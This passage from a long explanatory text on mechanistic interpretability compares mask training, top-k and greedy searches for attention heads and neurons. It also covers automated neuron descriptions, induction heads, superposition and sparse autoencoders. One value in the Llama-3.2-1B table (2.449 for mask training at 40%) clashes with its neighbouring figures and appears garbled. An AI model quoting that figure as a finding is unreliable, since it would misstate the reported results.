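which is zero at m_i = ½(1 + λ₁/λ₂), or 0.55 in this case. (The paper prints a minus sign before λ₁/λ₂, but differentiating the penalty gives a plus.) The penalty pushes values below 0.55 towards 0 and values above it towards 1, unless the metric pushes harder the other way. Both λs start low and rise during training, so that the algorithm can explore before it has to commit. Without the λ₁ term, the algorithm didn't reach a small set, and without the λ₂ term, the sets it found had smaller effects.

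Starting each value at 0.5 helps gradient descent find units that interact. Suppose the effect of ablating A and B is m_A × m_B, as it could be when each backs up the other. If both values start at zero, changing either one alone has no effect, but if both start at 0.5, the slope for each is 0.5, so both rise. However, a real model may respond differently to half-changed activations, and gradient descent can settle on a set that is only locally best. The penalty also doesn't include S, so a researcher has to tune the λs to get a set of the size she wants. In tests with S = 1, the algorithm gave no single-unit answer in three of nine cases.

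### An earlier mask with two requirements

In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) trained a mask over all 1,600 heads and 40 MLPs of LLaMA-13B to find the components that fetch a variable's value in prompts such as "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =". They changed the components' outputs only at the last token.

The loss combined two requirements. If the other prompt has a different value for x, patching the chosen components should make the model give the other prompt's answer. If the other prompt has a different operation, such as minus for plus, patching them should change nothing, because fetching x doesn't depend on the operation. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems, counting only the first digit of the answer.

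| Components patched | New value, + and − | New operation, + and − | New value, × | New operation, + and × |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
| Ten chosen by the first requirement | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
| Ten chosen by both | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

With the first requirement alone, training selected ten MLPs, nearly all in late layers. These MLPs probably carry the finished answer, so overwriting them changes the output regardless of why the answers differ. With both requirements, training selected nine heads, mostly in the middle layers, and one MLP. This set also worked for multiplication, which was not in the training data. The second requirement builds a selectivity test into the search. The table shows that a set can score 93% on the main metric and still fail such a test badly.

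Yan and colleagues' algorithm differs from Davies and colleagues' in the transformed metric and the penalty. Davies and colleagues' penalty grows with the square root of the patched fraction, so a half-patched unit receives 71% of the penalty of a fully patched one. They round the values only at the end of training and found that this usually made little difference. When Yan and colleagues tried this method on gender bias in GPT-2 small, many values stayed near 0.5, and the method produced sets of only certain sizes. Both findings may be right, since the tasks and penalty strengths differ. The penalty strength was 0.03 in Davies and colleagues' work and 0.00001 in the run Yan and colleagues plot.

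Yan and colleagues ran their own algorithm on the variable task and also got ten components in LLaMA-13B (eight heads and two MLPs). Five of the heads are among the nine that Davies and colleagues found. Two random sets of ten would almost never share five members, but the other five components in each set differ.

*Causal Head Gating* (2025) scores heads another way, by how much they help the model with a task, and compares these scores with the results of patching heads one at a time. Heads that mattered under patching had clearly higher scores on average, in both tasks with example answers in the prompt and tasks with abstract patterns.

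### The comparison on attention heads

Yan and colleagues compared their algorithm with top-k selection, greedy selection and the best of 1,000 random sets. The table gives the effects on Winogender when each method chooses 20% of the heads, with run times in minutes in brackets. They left out greedy selection where it would have taken more than two days.

| Model | Best random set | Top-k | Greedy | Mask training |
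|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.032 (3.54) | 0.041 (0.50) | 0.045 (23) | 0.044 (0.79) |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.153 (7.23) | 0.201 (2.76) | 0.224 (357) | 0.218 (1.56) |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.078 (24.8) | 0.175 (29.4) | – | 0.190 (3.45) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.035 (29.4) | 0.042 (13.0) | – | 0.046 (3.21) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.383 (20.7) | 0.416 (10.3) | – | 0.444 (1.90) |

In GPT-2 medium, mask training achieves 97% of the score of greedy selection, and top-k selection achieves 90%. The times reported for greedy selection are for choosing 40% of the heads. Choosing 20% takes about 56% as many runs, or roughly 200 minutes, which is still more than a hundred times as long as mask training.

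In the GPT-2 models, mask training took about as long as 140 to 230 of the runs that top-k selection makes, so it was slower than top-k selection for 144 heads and faster for 384. Yan and colleagues don't state whether these times include their search for good values of λ₁ and λ₂. If the times exclude it, mask training's real speed advantage is smaller.

Sets with similar scores can contain different units. In GPT-2 small on Winobias, the set from mask training shared about 22 of its 28 heads with the greedy set and about 17 with the top-k set.

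Llama-3.2-1B shows what top-k selection can miss.

| Share of heads chosen, Winogender | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best random set | 0.326 | 0.383 | 0.387 | 0.418 |
| Top-k | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.400 | 0.366 |
| Mask training | 0.366 | 0.444 | 0.477 | 2.449 |

The top-k score falls as the set grows, so the added heads reduce the joint effect even though they rank next in the sweep. At 40%, the best random set scores higher than the top-k set. At 10%, top-k selection beats mask training by 0.450 to 0.366, contrary to Yan and colleagues' statement that their method wins at every size. Mask training therefore did not find the best set of that size.

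### When the metric runs away

The results for neurons (here, MLP output coordinates) look far more dramatic. Yan and colleagues used the professions data from the gender study. The table lists their scores next to the total effect that Vig and colleagues measured when they changed the profession to "man" or "woman".

| Model | Total effect | Top-k, up to 5% | Mask training, up to 5% | Top-k, up to 15% | Mask training, up to 15% |
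|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 130.9 | 47 | 58 | 149 | 2,308 |
| GPT-2 small | 112.3 | 85 | 146 | 141 | 8,655 |
| GPT-2 medium | 116.0 | 103 | 68 million | 125 | 68 million |
| GPT-2 XL | 225.2 | – | 190,000 | – | 660 billion |

Mask training was also much faster. In GPT-2 medium it took about four minutes, and top-k selection took more than 17 hours.

An effect of 68 million means that the ratio of the two pronouns' probabilities grew by a factor of about 68 million. After "The nurse said that", this would raise the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to about 9.5 million, so the probability of "she" would have to be below one in nine million. When the prompt began with "The man" instead, the ratio was only 13.1. The average effect could also come mostly from a few extreme prompts.

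Each new activation is one the model produces on the other prompt, but the combination is not. Yan and colleagues observe that about half the units raise the metric and half lower it. Changing the word changes all of them, so their effects partly cancel. An algorithm that maximises the metric selects the units that raise it and leaves out those that lower it. The result is less strange on a logarithmic scale. The natural logarithm of 68 million is about 18, and that of the change produced by changing the word is about 4.8, so the selected neurons have nearly four times the effect on that scale.

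Such a set shows what a researcher can make the model do, which may be useful for editing, but it is poor evidence of what the model normally does. To explain the model's normal behavior, she could instead look for the smallest set that reproduces the total effect. Yan and colleagues' algorithm can also handle this version of the problem. Even then, a few units that all push the output strongly in one direction might match the total effect that the model normally produces with units pushing in both directions.

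The strength of neurons also makes it hard to search heads and neurons together. When Yan and colleagues searched both in one pool, the algorithm selected almost only neurons. They had to group each layer's neurons into a single component before any heads appeared in the result.

### Checking a chosen set

The first check, as after a sweep, is to measure faithfulness on held-out prompts. Fitting more values raises the risk of an inflated score. Yan and colleagues fitted 384 mask values for GPT-2 medium to 44 Winogender sentences and report no separate test scores for the gender data. Davies and colleagues did set aside problems for testing, as did Butler and colleagues.

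Random sets of equal size show how much of a score comes from size alone. Comparing with the best of 1,000 random sets is stricter than comparing with the average one. In GPT-2 medium, top-k selection of a fifth of the heads scored 0.201, only 0.048 more than the best random set, which scored 0.153. Random sets of neurons did far worse relative to top-k selection. In GPT-2 small, the best random set of up to 5% of neurons scored 0.56, while top-k selection scored 85.

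Repeated runs show how much the result depends on chance, but runs that choose different sets may still have found the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports 75 runs of ACDC across five Pythia models. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, but the five conditions differed in how common the tokens were in the training data. Each model had three runs per condition.

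When the researchers tested each circuit on every condition, they found little evidence that the models had special components for rare tokens. The circuits differed between conditions, and those for rare tokens were larger, but connections found for only one kind of token also helped with the other kinds. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most conditions gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Circuits from repeated runs within one condition also differed in structure but had the same function. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers on a task whose two rules used different components, and their tests detected the difference. The tests could have missed advantages of less than one to three percentage points of accuracy.

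They recommend keeping the connections that turn up in most runs. This can fail when a model has many backup connections. If each run keeps one of ten interchangeable connections at random, each connection turns up in about a tenth of the runs, and a majority vote discards all ten. Other researchers should therefore do what they did and test the connections shared by most runs in isolation.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which connections the test leaves active. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, even if the search chose only one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen connections.

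A researcher should also repeat the search with another metric, threshold and replacement value, because each can change which units the search selects. Sun avoids the threshold by scoring every connection and comparing the rankings for two tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, he compared addition problems with different numbers of digits and found about five families with similar rankings. The model's accuracy also differed between the families, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points depending on whether the longer number came first or second. Different rankings alone would not show that the model uses different mechanisms, given what Bayat Makou and colleagues found. The differences in accuracy make Sun's interpretation more plausible, but only swapping circuits between the families would test it directly.

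Researchers need common tasks and scores to compare search methods rather than single results. The circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and others, 2025) provides them. For sparsity, it considers how few components a circuit needs to reach high faithfulness. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that EAP-IG-inputs, which applies one of the integrated-gradients methods mentioned earlier to connections, has the best average score, with other gradient methods still competitive.

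So the leading method scores each connection separately, much as top-k selection does for units. Its lead doesn't prove that interactions are rare in the benchmark's tasks, since a method that allows for them can still lose by optimising badly or overfitting. The software library *CircuitKIT* (2026) makes it easier to run several methods on the same task. It puts thirteen search algorithms into one workflow, with six diagnostics and matched baselines for the circuits they find.

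## Working out what a chosen neuron or head does

A search for important units returns a list of units and their effects. It might show that a neuron in layer 7 raises the score of "are" without showing whether the neuron responds to plural nouns, the word "keys" or something else. To find out, a researcher compares the texts that activate the unit and tests any pattern she finds. The full procedure for a neuron has five steps.

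1. Run the model on a large, varied body of text, record the neuron's activation at every token, and collect the excerpts with the highest values.
2. Add excerpts from the middle and low end of its range, and some where it is inactive.
3. Write a short description of what the active excerpts share.
4. Use the description to predict the neuron's activations on new text, and compare the predictions with the real values.
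5. Work out what the description implies about the output, change the activation, and check whether the output changes that way.

Many studies stop before step 5. Feldhus and Kopf's 2025 survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, found that most automated tests of such descriptions are still correlational.

### Misleading top examples

The examples that activate a neuron most can suggest a clear pattern that disappears on other text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT. They took one vector per sentence from the final layer and treated each of its 768 coordinates as a neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described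 people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had been chosen at random or for their high activations. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons, compared with 4 of the 29 sets chosen at random. But they also both found one in 27 of the 33 sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 coordinates. A clear pattern in ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that particular neuron to represent it. Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

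Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons. BERT puts similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the extremes differ between datasets. They recommend testing a description on several datasets. Pooling the texts may not help, because the top ten texts could all come from the dataset where the neuron's values tend to be highest.

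### The rest of the range

Even with varied text, top examples cover very little of a neuron's activity. A neuron that is active on 1% of 10 million tokens has 100,000 activations, and the 20 highest are 0.02% of them. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) noticed that a behaviour sometimes depended on neurons whose activations were below the top range, where a description based on top examples might not hold.

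*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method for giving one neuron several descriptions. The method samples texts at a series of high percentiles of the neuron's activation, groups them by meaning into a fixed number of clusters, and labels each cluster separately. This can separate two unrelated topics that a single description would merge, but the samples still come from the upper part of the activation range.

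In models with gated MLPs, a neuron's activation can also be strongly negative, so Choi and colleagues describe positive and negative activations separately. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had its highest values on phrases like "east coast" and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest, which the highest-activating examples alone would not have shown.

### Descriptions written by a language model

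Reading excerpts by hand is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read excerpts in which each token was paired with the neuron's activation, rescaled to 0–10, and wrote a description of the neuron. Using only this description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other excerpts. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, so 1 means they rise and fall exactly together.

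OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 hidden neurons of GPT-2 XL. The descriptions scored only 0.151 on average, according to Choi and colleagues. OpenAI's announcement reports that descriptions of over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, that most of these neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people did.

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, improved the method and described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had a language model write 25 candidate descriptions for each end of each neuron's range. A smaller model, trained for this purpose, predicted the activations from each description, and they kept the description that gave the best predictions. Scores could differ greatly between candidates. For one neuron, "mentions of stability, reliability" and similar ideas scored 0.08, while a list of word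 fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The neuron apparently responded to spelling rather than meaning.

On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. With a scoring model that had not been trained on automated descriptions, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The expert could see the scores and revise, but wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, so part of the automated method's lead may come from having more attempts. The whole database cost about $21,000, or under five cents a neuron.

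These scores still depend mostly on top examples. Choi and colleagues used 20 top excerpts and five random ones for each neuron, while Bills and colleagues used five of each. A neuron might be active on "2000" but not on "2001", yet be described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%. The description can therefore get a nearly perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

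### False positives and false negatives

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's best descriptions of neurons more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that, by their count, scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list phrases that fit the description, put these into sentences and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the description.

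Across the 300 neurons, neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions (the precision), and 50% of the text that activated them fit the descriptions (the recall). One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this sample, descriptions with higher GPT-4 scores were not more accurate.

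Some of the trouble comes from vague wording. More than 30% of all the descriptions contained the phrase "related to". If a neuron is described as responding to "pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether pasta should activate it, so a test with pasta has no right answer.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues for judging a description by how well it fits the neuron's activations rather than by comparing it with a supposedly correct description, because many neurons may not have a single correct one. Comparison makes more sense when the role is already known. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compares descriptions of circuit components with the components' known roles and grades them from 0 to 2. For example, one component marks whether each token is the letter "x", and a description that states this scores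 2.

### Whether the description predicts the effect

A neuron can be active on years without the model using it to process them. Huang and colleagues tested for this by having the model complete prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation on that prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer "2001".

Huang and colleagues grouped neurons with similar descriptions, such as those for numbers or locations, and overwrote growing shares of them, starting with the neurons whose descriptions scored highest. On most tasks, with numbers the exception, this worked no better than overwriting random neurons. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations followed the relevant words worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20% chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect. That is still hundreds of neurons,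 and they found no task on which overwriting a single neuron changed the answer as expected.

This test is demanding because a neuron that moves the output a fifth of the way towards "2001" scores zero if the model still answers "2024". The result shows that the descriptions were a poor guide to which neurons to edit, but individual neurons may still have had some effect on years.

A description of a neuron's inputs may also leave its effect open. OpenAI's example is a neuron that is active on full stops. It might tell the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. To find out, a researcher can look at the neuron's output weights. If w is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream per unit of activation a, and u_t is the vector that the model uses to score token t, then

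direct effect on the logit of t ≈ a × (u_t · w)

This leaves out the final rescaling and anything later layers do with the neuron's output, so it works best near the end of the model.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) combines the usual top-activating examples with two methods based on the output. The combination did best at predicting both what activates a unit and how the unit affects the output. *ADAG* (2026) uses separate prompts to have a language model describe what activates a neuron and which continuations the neuron contributes to.

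### Neurons with a clear role

Some neurons have roles that are easy to state. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for them by comparing five copies of a model trained from different random starting weights. They guessed that a neuron found in every copy is more likely to have a single meaning. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy with the most correlated activations over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the neuron's best correlation with random mixtures of neurons from this correlation, then averaged the difference over the other copies.

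Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if the result was above 0.5, a cutoff they acknowledge is arbitrary. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. These figures don't measure how many neurons have a clear role, because a neuron that exists in only one copy of the model could still have one.

The universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation, and many fell into a few families.

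| Family | When the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Unigram | The current token is a particular word or part of a word |
| Alphabet | The token is a particular letter or, more weakly, starts with it |
| Previous-token | The token before has some property, such as containing a comma |
| Position | The token is at certain positions in the text |
| Syntax | The text contains, for example, a negation, a plural or a certain verb form |
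| Semantic | The text is about a topic, such as medicine or places in Canada |

Some neurons are easier to understand from their effects than from when they are active. From about halfway through GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the scores of a set of related tokens, such as years, become more common. In the last layers, many neurons instead lower the scores of such a set. These suppression neurons are most active when the next token is in that set, so a description based only on when they are active might be "predicts years", the opposite of their effect. Gurnee and colleagues think that suppression neurons correct overconfident predictions.

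One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium hardly changes the logits directly but has unusually large weights. When its activation was fixed at higher values, the residual stream grew, the final LayerNorm divided everything by a larger number, and the model became less certain. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, for example, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Halving both logits changes the probabilities to 73% and 27% without changing their order. But in some cases raising the activation made the model more certain, so this account may be incomplete.

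*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through training. More than 80% were still universal at the next stage, and ablating them made the model's predictions significantly worse. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that universal neurons have large weights, so we would expect removing them to matter. But many also have near-duplicates, which is one possible reason why overwriting a single neuron, even one with a clear role, may change little.

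### Reading an attention head

A head's output is a vector, so researchers can't rank texts by a single activation as they do for neurons. Instead, they study where the head gets its information and what it does with that information.

We can answer the first question from the attention weights α_ij. Feldhus and Kopf cite research on a translation model in which some heads attended to neighbouring tokens, some followed grammatical relations and others focused on rare words. But a head can give a token a large weight and still move little information from it. Heads often put most of their attention on the first token of the text, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this is how a head switches off. For the median head in GPT-2 medium, the vector from the first token was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. If such a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token and 10%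 on an average one, the average token still contributes a vector about twice as long as the first token does.

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that control this switch. When they removed one neuron's positive activations from the input to a head in the next layer, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew. The neuron therefore reduces that head's output, which a reader could not learn from the excerpts that most activate the neuron.

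For the second question, let W_O be the matrix that maps the head's output into the residual stream. The head's direct effect on the logit of token t, when it predicts from position i, is

Σ_j α_ij (u_t · W_O v_j)

Each term shows how much the information from position j promotes or suppresses that token. As with neurons, this ignores the final rescaling and later layers. Feldhus and Kopf describe a related method, MAPS (Elhelo and Geva, 2025), which needs no prompts. It uses the head's weights to calculate how strongly attending to any token would promote any other. If "France" promotes "Paris" and "Japan" promotes "Tokyo", the head maps countries to capitals. Researchers can use MAPS to score heads on a list of such relations. Elhelo and Geva also had GPT-4o describe what heads do.

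A later neuron can also supply the missing number, because the metric in a mediation experiment can be the value of something inside the model, as Mueller and colleagues point out. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) starts from neurons that promote one particular token. It collects the prompts that activate such a neuron most, identifies the heads responsible, and uses GPT-4 to describe when those heads are active. Ablating a linked head lowered the token's probability more on prompts where the head was active than on others, which is the kind of check described in step 5. The top prompts came from at least two different kinds of text, which makes an illusion like the one in BERT less likely.

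### A worked case: induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose a text contains "the harbour master Petrov" and later "the harbour master". At the second "master", the head attends to "Petrov", the token that followed "master" the first time, and raises its score as the next token. (In this example, each word is one token.)

The head has to attend to "Petrov" without matching on the name itself. In the standard account, an earlier head attends from each position to the previous token and adds information about that token to the residual stream. The position of "Petrov" then holds the information that "master" came just before. The induction head's query at the second "master" matches this information, so the head attends to "Petrov" and copies it.

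A researcher can test this account's predictions on 50 random tokens followed by the same 50. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so only the repetition can help the model predict the next token.

- **Attention:** the token at position 75 is the same as at position 25, so the head should attend to position 26. If it spread its attention evenly, position 26 would get 1/75, or 1.3%. An average of 80% over the second half would be strong evidence.
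- **Output:** the largest direct effect should be on the token that the head attends to.
- **Changing the input:** if the researcher replaces the token at position 26, the head should promote the new token at position 75.
- **Ablation:** without the induction head, the model should predict the second half less well. Without the earlier head, the induction head should lose track of position 26.

A small drop after ablation wouldn't refute the account, because another induction head may compensate. The previous-token neurons in the table could also supply some of the information that the earlier head normally provides. Gurnee and colleagues make this point about such neurons in general and note that redundant paths complicate ablation studies.

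Induction heads seem to recur in different language models. Gurnee and colleagues cite Olsson and others (2022) as evidence for this.

### When a head does more than one job

A head that passes all these tests on random tokens may still do something else in ordinary text. To check, a researcher can collect the positions in ordinary text where the head's output has a large effect and discard those where the current token has appeared before. If any positions remain, "induction head" describes only part of what the head does.

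Finding one head in several circuits is weaker evidence that it does different jobs. Gurnee and colleagues cite research by Merullo and others (2023) showing that models reuse some components for different tasks, but a reused head could be doing the same job each time. For example, copying a name is useful both for finding an indirect object and for continuing a repeated list.

A head's weights also allow for separate jobs. In GPT-2 small, a vector x_j from the residual stream passes through a bottleneck of 64 numbers on its way through the head. If W_V is the matrix that turns x_j into v_j, and we leave out constant terms, then we can write the whole operation as a sum of at most 64 parts:

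W_O W_V x_j = Σ_k s_k (q_k · x_j) p_k

Part k measures how far x_j points in the direction q_k, multiplies the result by a fixed strength s_k, and writes it to the residual stream in the direction p_k. One part might carry the identity of a name while another carries its position in the sentence. Because q_k · x_j is a single number, a researcher can rank texts by it and follow the same five steps as for a neuron, then remove that part alone and see which behaviour changes. But all the parts share the same attention weights, so they can't draw on different positions at the same time. The decomposition is also purely mathematical, so a part need not have a meaning people can recognise.

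## Why one neuron often carries several concepts, and when to use other units

Even testing every set of neurons might not turn up one that matches a given concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Ablating it to learn how a model handles dates would also disturb how the model handles the other three kinds of text.

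A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough for them to observe this directly.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose two neurons store three concepts: whether a text is French, whether it is about cooking, and whether it contains a date. Each concept has a direction, which is the pair of numbers it adds to the two activations when it is present. The directions are (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for cooking and (−0.5, −0.87) for dates. They all have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. As in the toy networks, the activations can be negative.

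To recover a concept, the network projects the activations onto the concept's direction by taking their dot product. It then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Projections (French, cooking, date) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
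| Date | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The network recovers whichever concept is present. But neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, and neuron 2 responds to two.

Two neurons form only three non-empty sets, so we can test every set. The next table gives the reading for each concept, when only that concept is present, after we zero the neurons in each set.

| Neurons set to zero | French | Cooking | Date |
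|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The search covered every set of neurons and found none that removes one concept and leaves the other two alone, because no set corresponds to a concept. A faster computer or a better search method would not help.

A researcher who knows the directions can do better. To remove French, she multiplies the French reading after the ReLU by (1, 0) and subtracts the result from the activations. This leaves (0, 0) if only French is present, and changes nothing if only cooking is present, because the French reading is then 0.

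### Why a network would store concepts this way

The ReLU makes this arrangement worthwhile. Suppose each of the three concepts is present alone a third of the time, and we measure the error as the sum of the squared differences between the readings and the true values. Storing two concepts, one per neuron, gives an error of 1 whenever the third is present, or 0.33 on average. Storing all three without a ReLU gives two false readings of −0.5 every time, for an error of 0.5. Shortening the directions can lower this to 0.33 at best. The ReLU reduces the error to zero because it sets the negative readings to zero.

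The arrangement also depends on concepts rarely occurring together. In a French recipe, the activations (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87) add up to (0.5, 0.87), so both concepts read 0.5 instead of 1. If the recipe also has a date, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and all three readings are zero. If each concept is present independently in 5% of texts, about 5% of the texts with any of them have more than one, compared with 57% if each is present in half of all texts.

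Elhage and colleagues trained networks of the form

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

to reproduce a list of concepts x from a shorter list of activations h. The columns of W are the concepts' directions, and b is a list of biases. With five concepts and two activations, the result depended on how often concepts were present. When they were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each causes a false reading of about 0.31 for the other, which a negative bias can remove.

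The triangle in the worked case is the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare concepts. Larger networks have room for more concepts. In n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n.

These networks were trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. "Concept" is also hard to define outside a toy model. They considered three definitions and preferred a somewhat circular one, in which a concept is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron.

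### Which axes are natural

Whether to expect concepts to line up with neurons depends on which vector the neurons belong to. Suppose we rotated the whole residual stream and applied the opposite rotation wherever a later layer reads from it. Apart from details of the rescaling step, the model would compute the same output, but every coordinate of the stream would have a different meaning. The architecture therefore does little to push training toward putting a concept on one coordinate rather than spreading it over many.

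Hidden MLP neurons are different because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. A ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the output depends on the axes along which the ReLU is applied. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and usually reserve the word "neuron" for them.

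This affects how we should read earlier studies of coordinates that have no nonlinearity of their own. The neurons in Vig and colleagues' gender study were mostly residual-stream coordinates, and Yan and colleagues searched over MLP output coordinates. Bolukbasi and colleagues found clear patterns at least as often for random directions in BERT's final layer as for its coordinates, which is less surprising if nothing distinguishes those coordinates from other directions.

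Attention heads are natural units in the sense that each computes its own attention weights. But the 64 individual coordinates of a head's output are no more natural than those of the residual stream, because rotating the vectors v_j inside the head and undoing the rotation in the output matrix would leave the model's output unchanged.

Even a privileged basis only encourages concepts to line up with neurons. When a network has more concepts than neurons, some of them can't.

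### Other causes of mixed neurons

Superposition is one of several possible causes of polysemanticity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes the two and says that superposition may account for only some of the polysemantic neurons we see.

A neuron can respond to several concepts even without superposition, when the network has as many neurons as concepts. For example, if two neurons represent two concepts with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the directions are perpendicular and the concepts don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both concepts. If the argument about natural axes holds, this should be common in the residual stream and less common among hidden neurons.

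A neuron can also come to carry several concepts by chance. A network's weights are random before training, so one neuron may happen to respond slightly to two concepts, and training can strengthen both responses. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result by Lecomte and others that this can happen even when there are more neurons than concepts. If this is the main cause, making a model wider would not necessarily give every concept its own neuron.

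Some neurons may also look polysemantic when they are not. For example, one spelling rule explains the top excerpts for Choi and colleagues' "stab" neuron, but someone who sorted them by meaning could have counted several unrelated topics.

Evidence from language models suggests that the mix of shared and dedicated neurons varies between layers. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* reports experiments by Gurnee and others (2023) in which early layers tended to hold many concepts in superposition, while middle layers had dedicated neurons for some high-level concepts. In the toy networks, too, important concepts kept their own dimension longest as concepts became rarer.

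The toy networks also cast doubt on Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues' guess that a neuron found in every copy of a model is more likely to have a single meaning. The guess would follow if each copy mixed concepts at random, but Elhage and colleagues found that the mixing depends on which concepts occur together. Concepts that never occur together tend to share a dimension, with opposite signs, while concepts that often occur together tend to get perpendicular directions. Copies trained on the same text could therefore develop the same polysemantic neurons.

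### Directions as units

If concepts are directions, a researcher can look for the directions instead of the neurons. A sparse autoencoder does this without being told which concepts to find. It is a small added network that takes an activation vector x, computes a longer list of features f, and rebuilds the vector from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the matching entry of f measures how strongly that direction is present. Some versions use another nonlinearity. In the worked case, an autoencoder with three features that used the three directions in both matrices would separate the concepts perfectly if only one were present at a time.

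In their survey, Mueller and colleagues judge that features from a well-trained autoencoder are usually easier to interpret than neurons, but they doubt that anyone can yet measure this reliably. A researcher can also start with a particular concept and train a direction until changing the activations along it changes the output as expected for that concept.

Both approaches have drawbacks, the first of which is size. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used autoencoders with eight times as many features as inputs. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, each autoencoder has 32,768 features and adds about 268 million parameters. Using one for each of the 32 layers adds 8.6 billion, more than the model itself has.

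An autoencoder also rebuilds the vector imperfectly, whereas the neurons reproduce their layer exactly. If the model runs on x̂ instead of x, its behaviour changes. The researcher can prevent this by adding the difference back, but part of the computation then passes through that difference, which no feature explains.

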